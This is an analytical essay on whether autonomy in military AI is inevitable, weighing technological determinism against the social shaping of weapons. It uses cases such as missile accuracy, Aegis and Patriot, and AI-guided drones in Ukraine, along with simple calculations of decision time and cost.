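A simple calculation shows how much time matters. Suppose that a state which declines a technology has a chance *r* each year of facing a serious military test, and that without the technology it fails the test with probability *d*. Failure means that it either adopts the technology or falls. Its chance of still holding out after *T* years is

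(1 − *rd*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

If a test comes once in 20 years on average and *d* is one half, about half of such states will have given way after 27 years. If a test comes once in 200 years and *d* is one tenth, it takes nearly 1,400 years for half to give way. These figures are invented, and they leave out the possibility that a government adopts a technology in anticipation, before any test. Selection through actual defeat can therefore be quick among states that fight often, but almost irrelevant among states that rarely fight.

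### Electricity or the submarine

The theory's implications also depend on what kind of technology AI is. Ding and Dafoe argue that AI is closer to electricity than to a single weapon, which is how analysts too often treat it. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and becomes fully useful only after people redesign other things around it. Aircraft engines also improved for decades, but they have far fewer uses.

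Early forecasters expected electricity to produce spectacular weapons. One forecast, published in a magazine in 1911, was that invisible currents would blow up enemy ammunition stores by 1950. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of their guns, while factories with electric motors produced weapons in far greater numbers. American industry did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, four decades after the main inventions. The submarine spread much faster. The first modern one appeared in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets.

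Ding and Dafoe use Russia to test whether the difference lies in the technology or in the country. Before the First World War, the Russian military trained scientists, sponsored research and subsidised electrical firms. It still fell far behind Britain in electrical technology because it had no broad civilian industry to draw on. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and German forces could read Russian marching orders. But Russia stayed much closer to Britain in submarines. One class of Russian submarine sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, compared with fifteen sunk by British submarines there.

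This is only one comparison, and Russia's dependence on German submarine engines makes it less clear. Still, it shows that the simple version of the selection argument is incomplete, because Russia had powerful rivals, knew what it lacked and tried hard to get it, and still failed. Paul Scharre takes a similar view of the present, according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him. He sees the United States and China in an "adoption competition" between organisations, and notes that AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget.

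Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effect might not arrive until around the 2050s. Recent military use of AI makes that look slow. Thomas Reinhold cites the war in Ukraine as evidence of how quickly armed forces take up commercial AI, and US forces reportedly used a commercial model to help organise attacks on Iran in 2026. Early use is compatible with a long transition, since navies first used radio in war in 1904, decades before radar. But Ding and Dafoe's date is less convincing than their forecast of wide effects, because an army can install software much faster than it can build power stations, and they themselves cite evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have produced benefits sooner.

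The comparison with electricity suggests that no great power will do without military AI, just as none could have fought without electricity by 1940. But it weakens the claim that autonomy is inevitable, because a general need for AI does not create a need for any particular use of it. Ding and Dafoe expect AI's largest effects in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support, uses that may still leave a person to approve each attack.

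Unlike a state that declined submarines and so had none, a state that declines autonomy may own every part of an autonomous weapon and simply have a rule against using it autonomously. Holding back then puts it at less of a disadvantage, because it can change its mind quickly if a rival does. That same ability gives a rival less reason to trust it.

### Can the theory be wrong?

A loose version of the theory can explain any outcome. Its proponents can say that competition made a state adopt autonomous weapons or, if the state did not adopt them, that competition was too weak or has not yet had time to work. Without a deadline for the predicted adoption, no observation could count against the theory.

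Matthijs Maas describes in *No True Scotland* how determinists protect such claims by excluding societies that took unusual technological paths, on the grounds that they were not proper technological civilisations. Maas accepts that competition has mattered a great deal but warns of survivorship bias. People assume that the societies that lasted were saved by their tools, when the reason may have been luck or geography. Walton argues in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) that military historians have mostly avoided the debate about determinism and can slip into determinist explanations without noticing.

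Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, makes the loose claim openly in its essay "The future of AI is already written". Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects such total determinism and argues that people can still choose to develop some technologies before others.

Dafoe's version is easier to test, as long as researchers measure the rivalry and the advantage before looking at who adopted what. If it is right, states that hold back should mostly be sheltered ones, such as islands or members of strong alliances, and they should adopt the technology when they lose that protection. Countries at war should drop their objections faster than countries at peace. If threatened and safe states adopted autonomous weapons at the same rate, fashion or salesmanship would be a better explanation than competition. Even stronger evidence against his version would be a state that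 faced an armed rival for generations, declined a weapon of proven value and suffered no loss.

Japan and the British grid both fit these predictions, but they are weak tests. Dafoe looked for a society that had defied military competition, and he says few cases are as clean as Japan's. Such a case shows that competition can override a society's choice. To find out how often it does, researchers would need a list of attractive weapons chosen without regard to what happened in each case.

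### Delay and lasting abstention

If the theory is right, governments have more freedom over the next ten years than over the next hundred. In the calculation above, a state can hold out for a long time when *rd* is small, but if *rd* stays at any fixed level above zero, the state's chance of holding out forever is zero. It can hold out forever only if the danger disappears or keeps shrinking.

A government can lower either number. Settling disputes lowers *r* by making a military test less likely. Better jammers and decoys lower *d*, as would an agreement that kept the weapon from rivals. The government could also try to develop defences before the weapons they are meant to stop, which is the kind of choice Drago has in mind. Dafoe considers this idea important but difficult, because somebody has to identify two workable paths in advance and foresee where each leads.

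Heilbroner expected determinism to remain a problem until the public had far more control over technology. Dafoe's theory implies that control within one country would not be enough, because the pressure comes from outside the country. Governments can change that pressure, so his comparison with the tide fails on this point. After 1945 they made it much less dangerous to be a weak state, and they could make it dangerous again.

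## The argument that institutions and beliefs shape weapons

Many historians and sociologists of technology think that competition explains less than Dafoe claims. Supporters of *social shaping* hold that organisations, interests and beliefs determine which technologies people build and what form they take. Engineers, generals and budget committees can speed up or delay a better weapon, and they also decide what counts as better. If this is right, governments that expect rivalry to force them to adopt AI autonomy may be mistaking their own decisions for outside pressure.

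### The air tyre

Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, by the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984). They begin by asking which groups of people care about an object. The object has *interpretive flexibility* if these groups disagree about what it is for and whether it works. *Closure* comes when the disagreement ends and most people settle on one design.

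One of their examples is the air-filled bicycle tyre, which John Dunlop offered in the late 1880s as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, according to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes. It was ugly and hard to engineer, and racing cyclists did not mind vibration. But the tyre turned out to be faster, which won over racers and other important groups. Closure came because people had changed the problem the tyre was supposed to solve.

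The tyre really was faster, but its speed settled the argument only because influential cyclists cared about speed. People disagree about human approval of attacks in a similar way. A military lawyer may see it as a safeguard, while a drone crew facing jamming may see it as a weakness. A force may conclude that autonomy works better if it counts only how many drones reach a target, but may not if it also counts wrongful attacks.

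The sociologist Donald MacKenzie puts the point as a question, "Best for whom?" In his essay collection *Knowing Machines* (1996), he adds that a design can become the best because people adopted it. Each sale pays for more research and gives users more practice, so an early lead can grow until other designs cannot catch up. People may later think the design won because it was superior, even though it became superior only through being adopted.

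### Who wanted accurate missiles

MacKenzie's main military case is the guidance of nuclear missiles, the subject of his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). It is a demanding test of social shaping because every armed force would seem to want accuracy. Between the late 1950s and the late 1980s, the typical miss distance of American long-range missiles fell from a few kilometres to roughly a hundred metres. According to a synopsis on the bookseller Powell's website, MacKenzie argues that it is wrong to assume this improvement was a natural or inevitable consequence of technological change.

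How much accuracy is worth depends on the target. A large warhead that misses the centre of a city by a kilometre still devastates the city, but one that misses a concrete missile silo by a kilometre may leave it intact. A standard measure of a warhead's power against such hardened targets is

*Y*<sup>2/3</sup> / *d*<sup>2</sup>,

where *Y* is the explosive yield and *d* is the typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance does as much as multiplying the yield by eight. A government that only wanted to threaten cities therefore gained little from better guidance. One that wanted to destroy silos could build bigger warheads instead, as the Soviet Union did for years.

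Several American organisations had their own reasons to want accuracy. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT specialised in inertial guidance, which tracks a missile's position with onboard gyroscopes and accelerometers. Some early American missiles took radio commands from the ground instead, but an enemy could jam the signal or destroy the station. Draper spent decades refining his instruments and taught many officers who later worked on missile programmes.

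The US Air Force wanted accurate missiles because it needed a purpose for them once the Navy's Polaris submarines could threaten Soviet cities while hidden at sea. Accuracy would let the Air Force attack Soviet missiles and bases. The managers of Polaris cared more at first about delivering a reliable missile on time than about accuracy.

Airlines also bought inertial navigation, but once it could bring an aircraft close enough to its destination, they preferred cheaper and more reliable equipment to greater precision. Manufacturers responded, and the same basic technology developed in different directions for different customers.

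Some people considered accurate missiles dangerous because they might tempt a government to strike first. MacKenzie reports that these critics often felt unable to oppose greater accuracy because they assumed that it was inevitable and that no arms control agreement could stop it. Their failure to oppose it helped make it possible. Yet governments could have agreed to limit the flight tests that engineers relied on to find and correct guidance errors.

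### Service identity and the American drone fleet

Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald study a more recent case in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025). They ask why remotely piloted aircraft came to dominate the US uncrewed arsenal, leaving the country poorly prepared to support a war like Ukraine's, with its small drones, loitering munitions and ground-launched missiles. They argue that beliefs and the identities of the armed services mattered more than technical merit. A 2026 review of the book in *Studies in Intelligence*, a CIA journal, quotes their judgment that service identities are "far more powerful than any capacity-based reasoning".

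They describe two beliefs that competed for funding. One was that military technology advances in sudden leaps and that whoever moves first wins. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for decades, did much to spread it. Rhodes writes in *Land Power Library*, an Australian Army book review, that Marshall's office translated Soviet research on automation in the 1980s, and that Marshall cultivated junior officers and civilians who later rose to senior posts. His followers wanted sensors and long-range weapons that could find and hit a major enemy's forces quickly.

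The other belief, which many officers drew from Vietnam, was that the American public would not tolerate heavy casualties. This was a reason to favour machines that kept troops out of danger. After the attacks of September 2001, this belief became the more influential of the two, and its best-known results were the Predator and Reaper drones. *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, another review, published in Strategic Studies Quarterly, reports the book's criticism that spending on such machines came at the expense of cruise missiles, mines and robust communications.

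The drones went mostly to the Air Force, although fighter pilots dominated its leadership. Schneider and Macdonald attribute this to the Air Force's insecurity about its status as an independent service, which made it eager to take on new missions. Even then, it preferred aircraft that could also serve its traditional roles.

The case shows that a military can remove the pilot from an aircraft without removing people from the decision to fire, two choices that people often confuse. For two decades, the United States invested heavily in aircraft without onboard pilots while remote crews kept control of the weapons.

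Reviewers have found weaknesses in the explanation. Rhodes thinks it gives too little weight to what commanders needed, since the Predator could watch an area for longer than crewed aircraft could. Wes Hutto, reviewing the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, finds the causes ambiguous, because the champions of a technology succeeded only when a war suited it. The reviewer in Studies in Intelligence objects that the book barely covers the CIA, which pioneered the use of the Predator. This gap is serious because, if an agency with no fighter pilots and a different culture wanted the same aircraft, practical need may explain more than service identity does.

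### American optimism about new weapons

Faith in military revolutions has often led American officials to expect too much too soon. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Texas National Security Review), Lin (2026) compares what officials and contractors promised with what happened.

| Technology | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nike-X missile defence | In 1966, the Army secretary said engineers had solved all the major problems | A later system, Safeguard, opened one site in 1975 and closed it within months |
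| Several warheads on one missile (MIRV) | In 1971, the defence secretary called it the last frontier of US nuclear advantage | The Soviet Union soon built its own, on larger missiles |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Its director said the US could do "just about anything, technically" | The programme spent tens of billions of dollars and deployed no defensive weapons |
| Future Combat Systems | Lighter Army brigades would link vehicles, robots and sensors | The Army spent at least $19 billion before cancellation |
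| Airborne laser | A former Air Force secretary suggested it might rank with the atomic bomb | The Pentagon mothballed it in 2011; the aircraft would have had to circle inside enemy airspace |
| Rail gun | A Navy official foresaw a "revolutionary leap" in naval guns | The Navy cancelled it in 2021 after 15 years and about $500 million |
| Hypersonic missiles | The Army called its version "game-changing" | Russia used such missiles in Ukraine without decisive effect |

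Some of this optimism comes from ordinary errors of judgment, such as planning around the best case. Lin thinks the armed forces' "can-do" culture adds to it. On Future Combat Systems, for example, managers believed they had to stay positive to keep people motivated. Managers also compete for funding, and one who admits serious doubts may lose the programme before anyone learns whether it works. Outsiders can't tell whether an optimistic manager believes the forecast or is just using it to secure funding.

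MIRVs illustrate what Lin calls the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that one new weapon will bring a permanent advantage. After the Soviet Union caught up, each side could destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis. A lead in autonomous weapons could be just as brief and leave both sides in a similar position.

Lin discusses AI separately because it has so many uses, and finds a mixed record. The US Air Force uses it to predict faults in more than 3,000 aircraft. But an experimental algorithm trained to recognise a single missile from an oblique angle did badly when testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, and its confidence score for wrong answers was 90 per cent. AI has improved greatly since that test, but the result shows that an officer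 needs more than a confidence score to judge a target.

These cases do not show how often optimistic forecasts fail, because Lin chose them to illustrate a pattern. Pessimists have been wrong too. In 1977, government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system now called GPS because its intended users had not formally established a need for it. Lin concludes that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Official confidence is therefore poor evidence that machines will make most military decisions within ten years, though past disappointments do not rule out that happening eventually.

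### How a forecast can fulfil itself

A belief in progress can help produce it. MacKenzie gives the example of supercomputers, which designers once expected to become about ten times faster every five years. The designer of one machine, the ETA10, therefore aimed for ten times the speed of its predecessor. New chips would make it only four times faster, so he used several processors at once to gain the remaining factor of 2.5. Designers used the forecast to judge how fast a machine had to be to compete. It also discouraged them from attempting anything much faster, which would have been riskier and more expensive.

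Military budgets could work in the same way, because an army that cuts its troops in the expectation of robots will eventually need the robots. *Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, compares forecasts of robot armies to self-fulfilling prophecies. In 2014, the US general Robert Cone suggested that robots could replace a quarter of American troops by 2030, and the head of Britain's armed forces made a similar forecast in 2020. The British Army has shrunk from 109,600 soldiers in 2000 to 76,950. In its 2025 budget, the Pentagon requested $310 billion for buying and developing equipment, nearly 40 per cent of the total, while its active force was the smallest since 1940.

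The figures do not prove that forecasts caused the cuts. American forces missed their 2023 recruiting goals by 41,000 people, which suggests that they wanted more troops than they could recruit. Some such forecasts have also been wrong, including a British analyst's 2017 prediction that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025.

Military doctrine can also turn a forecast into a requirement. If war plans assume that a headquarters will attack thousands of targets a day, its staff cannot examine each one, and the planners have made human approval a bottleneck. People who accept that uncrewed systems are the future also have no reason to compare them with crewed ones. Strategic Studies Quarterly retells a scene from Schneider and Macdonald's book in which an exasperated Marine tells other service members that "Unmanned is the future," so it doesn't matter whether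 they think crewed systems are better.

Threat estimates can have an even larger effect, because they change what a rival does. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a few, yet the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles over the following years. Soviet leaders then faced a real American lead and built many more missiles. In the delegation game, a government that overestimates *q*, the chance that its rival will delegate, may delegate first, and if the rival follows, the mistaken estimate will look correct.

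But a forecast can also come true whether or not anyone believes it. Let *P*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that autonomy spreads if governments believe it is inevitable, and *P*<sub>0</sub> the probability that it spreads if they do not. The effect of the belief is *P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>. If *P*<sub>1</sub> is 90 per cent and *P*<sub>0</sub> is 80 per cent, autonomy would probably spread even without the belief, but if *P*<sub>0</sub> is 20 per cent, it probably would not. Governments that held the belief would probably see autonomy spread in both cases, so its spread alone would not show which case was true.

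To tell real competitive pressure from a belief that autonomy is inevitable, researchers could compare governments that face similar threats but disagree about whether it is inevitable. If they all adopt autonomy at about the same rate, the forecast was probably correct. Rising spending suggests real pressure if it follows the machines' success in battle, and belief if it comes before any good trial or rival programme. If governments learn that they overestimated a rival and carry on as before, the rival was probably not their main reason for pursuing autonomy.

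Expectations can attract money and talent to a technology, but they cannot make it work or make it worth the cost. The rail gun failed despite enthusiastic supporters and 15 years of funding, as heat still wore out its barrels quickly. MacKenzie gives a similar example from civil aviation, where many people in the 1960s expected airliners to keep getting faster, but they did not.

### Does rivalry still set the direction?

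Determinists can accept most of this history. If Dafoe is right that choice matters in the short run and competition in the long run, organisations may affect a weapon's form and timing while competition determines the direction of its development.

The history of missile accuracy partly supports this reply. The United States and the Soviet Union had very different institutions, but both ended up with missiles accurate enough to threaten silos. Political resistance in Washington did not last. In 1969, President Nixon assured Senator Edward Brooke that the United States had no programme to develop multiple warheads for use against hardened targets. By 1974, Nixon's defence secretary was asking Congress to pay for greater accuracy. Even the Navy eventually built a submarine missile, Trident II, that could destroy silos.

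China and France fit the theory less well. Both had powerful enemies, but for decades they kept smaller forces for retaliating against cities and other large targets, and neither tried to match the superpowers' accuracy. A determinist could answer that they had less money and that France had American protection. But China had no nuclear protector after its break with the Soviet Union, and it survived, though no nuclear war has tested its choice. Rivalry pushed a state towards accuracy once it had decided to aim at enemy missiles, but it did not force every state to make that decision.

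MacKenzie himself accepts that competition limits choice. The historian David Noble argued that American managers automated machine tools to control their workers more than to make a profit. MacKenzie replies that any industry that put control ahead of profit would shrink or die unless something protected it from competition. Military funding arguably gave American toolmakers that protection for a time, but many later lost out to Japanese firms.

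Armed forces that rarely fight an equal enemy are under less pressure to adapt, so their habits can shape weapons for decades before a war exposes the mistakes. The war in Ukraine may be correcting one such habit. In 2023, after two decades of favouring a smaller number of expensive drones, the Pentagon announced a programme called Replicator to field drones in large numbers. The determinist reply that competition eventually corrects such habits is therefore more convincing for tasks that wars test often, such as hitting vehicles despite jamming, than for tasks that armies can only rehearse, such as using automated systems to direct a war between great powers.

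### Where governments can choose

If social shaping is even partly right, governments make important choices about autonomy long before anybody launches a weapon. A purchasing contract can require a link that lets an operator call a drone back, or omit it to save weight and money. These choices matter most while several designs still compete, because early orders pay for later improvements. A military that invests heavily in links that resist jamming will probably have better ones in ten years, and so less reason to do without human approval.

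Testing rules help determine which weapons reach the troops. Lin recommends independent reviews, teams that try to find a system's flaws, and fixed points at which officials stop a programme if the technology is not ready. In one trial, a squad of marines evaded a recognition system by turning somersaults, hiding under cardboard boxes and holding a small tree in front of them. If testers had asked the marines only to walk normally, the system might have seemed ready.

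Strict tests also affect how people treat a machine once they have it. MacKenzie finds that overconfidence in computer systems was a major factor in several accidents, and suggests that wariness may be an important reason serious accidents have been rare. In the delegation game, strict testing can lower the risk, *c*, and give a government a better estimate of it.

A third choice is how to define terms. The American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" also has interpretive flexibility, since it leaves open whether a commander's approval of the mission is enough. If officials decide that an operator must also have the time and information to refuse a particular target, many weapons will not meet the requirement. Officials could settle the meaning in the update of Directive 3000.09 that the White House ordered in 2026.

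A government can make all these choices for itself, but not for its rivals. The risk it takes by choosing strict rules depends on how often the delay from human approval would decide a real fight.

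## Where speed decides the outcome

Waiting for human approval can lose a fight only if it uses up much of the time available. A ship's crew has only a second or two to respond to a missile a kilometre away, but a strike on a bridge can wait a day. Some drones in Ukraine fall between these extremes. They steer themselves over the last stretch of their flight, mostly for reasons that have little to do with reaction time.

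### A time budget for ship defence

Suppose a missile flies 3 metres above the waves towards a warship whose radar stands 20 metres above the water. The curve of the Earth hides the missile at first. In normal weather, the radar can detect it at a distance in kilometres of about

4.12 × (√*a* + √*m*),

where *a* and *m* are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. That gives a little over 25 kilometres. At 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, the missile covers 25 kilometres in 83 seconds. At 900 metres per second it takes 28.

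The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding, because its own missile needs time to fly out. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives figures for the Sea Sparrow, an older NATO ship-defence missile, which takes about 6 seconds to reach a target 1.5 kilometres away and 25 seconds to reach one at 6.5 kilometres. The equipment also needs time to track the target and launch. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), puts the time from detection to launch at 6 seconds for Rapier, a British land-based system. With those figures, the time left for a person to decide is

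(25,000 − *x*)/*v* − *f* − 6 seconds,

where *x* is the distance from the ship at which the two missiles meet, in metres, *v* is the attacker's speed, and *f* is the defending missile's flight time.

| Attacker's speed | Time from detection to impact | Left for a decision, interception at 6.5 km | Left for a decision, interception at 1.5 km | Time within a gun's 1.5 km range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
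| 300 m/s | 83 s | 31 s | 66 s | 5 s |
| 900 m/s | 28 s | None | 14 s | 1.7 s |

An officer facing one slow missile has half a minute to approve an early shot and about ten seconds to fire again if that shot misses. If the missile is fast, an early shot is impossible even if nobody hesitates, and the officer has 14 seconds to approve a single late shot. If four fast missiles arrive together, the officer has three and a half seconds for each.

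The Phalanx gun leaves no time for approval. Military Machine, a website about weapons, gives its range as 1.5 kilometres. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* gives a longer range of "a couple of miles" and puts supersonic missiles at half a mile to a mile per second, so even at that range the gun has only two to four seconds to stop one.

Speed therefore forces people out of the last layer of a ship's defence, and out of the layer before it when several fast missiles arrive at once. If an aircraft overhead spotted the fast missile earlier, at 100 kilometres, the crew would have 111 seconds before impact instead of 28. But a ship can't count on having an aircraft in the right place.

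Some tasks allow even less time. A rocket-propelled grenade travelling at 300 metres per second hits a tank 150 metres away in half a second. Israel's Trophy system detects such projectiles and destroys them close to the vehicle, and SIPRI reports that Israel lost far fewer armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2014 than in Lebanon in 2006. The United States pioneered this kind of protection but had still not fielded any by 2017. Nobody doubted that the task was too fast for a person, but the Army hesitated, partly because the explosions could kill nearby soldiers or civilians.

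### Phalanx and Aegis

The Phalanx gun needs little information to choose a target. According to SIPRI, its software checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within limits the crew can adjust. The radar then tracks both the target and the bullets, and the software corrects the aim until they meet. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) lists every step as automatic, from detecting the target to checking whether it was destroyed.

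These rules work because few harmless things fly at a warship at missile speed. On land, where mistakes are more likely to kill bystanders, the US version of the gun fires only at incoming projectiles, whereas the naval version can also fire at fast boats.

The Phalanx's combat record is thin for a weapon that supports so much of the argument. *Last line of defense*, a page by the gun's maker, RTX, describes its first engagement at sea, in January 2024, 44 years after it entered service. The gun stopped a Houthi cruise missile seconds before it would have hit the USS *Gravely*. The better evidence for automation may be the attack on the USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf in May 1987, when two Iraqi missiles struck the ship and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was still in standby mode.

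Aegis covers a much larger area than the Phalanx. It combines a powerful radar with software that ranks threats and assigns missiles to them. Its crew can approve each launch or let the software fire under preset rules. SIPRI reports that crews reserve the fully automatic mode for defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. A person normally decides whether to fire on aircraft, since they might be airliners.

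A person also made the decision to fire on 3 July 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's system had correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but officers who were under stress and already expected an attack believed it was a fighter descending towards them. A fully automatic system with badly chosen rules could also have fired, so the case shows only that hurried human approval can be a weak safeguard.

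### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles from the ground. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew approved the launch. A British board of inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have made them doubt the classification.

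The second case occurred on 2 April. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that after the first accident, Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire unexpectedly. When a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a shot. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched at once and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

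In the first case a person approved the machine's mistake, and in the second a person unintentionally removed the last barrier to it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) cites the finding that the Army trained operators to trust the software because the fastest threats would leave no time for anything else. That training made sense for a heavy missile attack, but most crews didn't face one. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the main fighting and only nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be friendly aircraft.

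Even a tiny error rate can make a machine dangerous when real targets are rare. The board recommended giving Patriot's operators more control, although Patriot is one of the systems that advocates of delegation cite most often.

### Strikes that can wait

Most attacks leave more time for decisions than missile defence does. The Cove gives operators of planned drone strikes "minutes to hours", and a fixed target such as a bridge may go through weeks of review. If an attack takes six hours to prepare, a two-minute check adds about half a per cent to that time. In missile defence, ten seconds of thought uses more than a third of the 28 seconds that the fast missile leaves.

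Mobile targets fall in between. If a rocket launcher will drive away ten minutes after a drone spots it, a two-minute human check uses a fifth of the time. Removing the check would help, but so would software that reported the launcher two minutes sooner. Nuclear warning also leaves minutes rather than seconds, but the consequences of a mistake make it a separate case.

A rule that required human approval except in last-second defence would therefore barely slow a military's planned attacks. If armed forces still stop requiring human approval for such attacks, they must have a reason other than speed.

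### Jamming, pilots and money

Three other reasons come from the war in Ukraine: the jamming and the pilot shortage that Hammes described, and the cost of drones that miss.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, describes guidance software for drones. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat, and the software steers the drone into it even if the link to the pilot fails. The paper puts the success rate at 70 to 80 per cent with the software, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without it. Soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the software, so they may be optimistic.

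Even a smaller improvement would save a lot of money. If a drone costs *k* and hits with probability *p*, the average cost per hit is *k*/*p*. Guidance that costs *m* and raises the probability to *p′* pays for itself when

(*k* + *m*)/*p′* < *k*/*p*, or *m*/*k* < *p′*/*p* − 1.

If *p* is 15 per cent and *p′* is 75 per cent, the software and its computer are worth buying at any price below four times that of the drone. If the true rise is only to 30 per cent, they are worth buying only below the price of the drone.

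This gain comes from software that keeps the drone on target after jamming cuts off the pilot's picture, which a pilot could not do however quickly they reacted. Faster reactions explain almost none of it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, after a flight of many minutes, and the pilot has already chosen the target by then.

Russia's decision to control drones through fibre-optic cables on a large scale suggests that jamming was the most urgent problem. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs an AI company, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian firms concentrated on AI guidance while Russia used cables, and that the cables worked far better. A soldier in the same article called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on rough ground. A drone on a cable still needs a skilled pilot for every flight and doesn't help anyone think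 faster. Its main advantage is that nobody can jam its link.

Cables add weight, can snag and reach only as far as the spool allows. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) describes other ways to maintain a link, including satellite connections, directional antennas and radios that switch between bands. AI guidance has also improved since the soldier's complaint. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, reports that this guidance spread widely on small quadcopters in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, and that it has largely solved the problem of jamming during the final approach.

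The shortage of people may matter more in the long run. According to CSIS, Ukrainian officers want above all to take soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has far more soldiers. But this does not require machines to choose targets. If a flight takes 20 minutes, a pilot can make three attacks an hour. If software does the flying and a person spends 20 seconds approving each target, the same person could approve 180 an hour. That sixtyfold gain comes entirely from automating the flight.

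| Pressure | What can relieve it while a person still approves | When approval gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Earlier detection, faster interceptors | Missiles in their last seconds, or many at once |
| Jamming | Cables, better links, approval before the final approach | Moving targets that a drone must find beyond any link |
| Too few pilots | Software that flies the drone | More simultaneous targets than the staff can check |
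| Cost | Guidance that wastes fewer drones | Rarely, since a check costs much less than a miss |

Speed matters more to the people under attack. A soldier who spots a drone 500 metres away has 18 seconds to shoot it down. If ten arrive together, the soldier has less than two seconds for each. Cheap drones in large numbers could therefore leave soldiers in every trench and on every supply road with as little time to react as ships' crews have, and make automatic guns as normal there as they are at sea. These guns would mostly fire at machines, which is easier to justify delegating than firing at people.

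### Who picks the target

The number of drones in use is a poor guide to how many choose their own targets. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that figure for battlefield strikes from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, but it includes drones that a pilot steers all the way. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Breaking Defense (2025) that she thought the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. Her estimate is of a goal, not of deliveries, and it includes drones that pursue a target a person chose as well as any that choose their own.

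In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator to identify the target. That has started to change. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts believe the drone selected its own target, partly because none of the about six drones in its group transmitted a radio signal. The Molniya drones that investigators examined also had cameras and small Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for an operator's link.

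The computer in an experimental Russian drone held unencrypted data that experts could read, including pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Operators had sent the drone to a petrol station, where its software was meant to pick out a propane tank. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded short of the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The evidence comes from one side in the war, though reporters photographed the computers in two other drones and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

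This was an autonomous weapon under the US Directive's definition, but its autonomy saved no decision time. A petrol station does not move, so the operators could have marked one of its tanks on a satellite image the day before. Selecting a tank on arrival helps a cheap drone that has no link to its operators and may arrive slightly off course. It also lets a force launch waves of drones without a pilot for each. People still decided to attack a petrol station, and a human pilot with the same orders might have killed more people.

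Such weapons remain a small part of the war. Meduza describes the Russian system as experimental and reports that Ukraine is testing its own drones that select targets in Crimea. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists said in November that forces had sometimes used drones that strike independently, but not widely. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses the Bumblebee, a drone that can operate with or without a pilot, made by a company owned by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop development", 2026) mentions the Bumblebee in its introduction to an interview with the communications director of a Ukrainian drone-AI company. He may be right that development can't be stopped, but his employer benefits if armies believe it.

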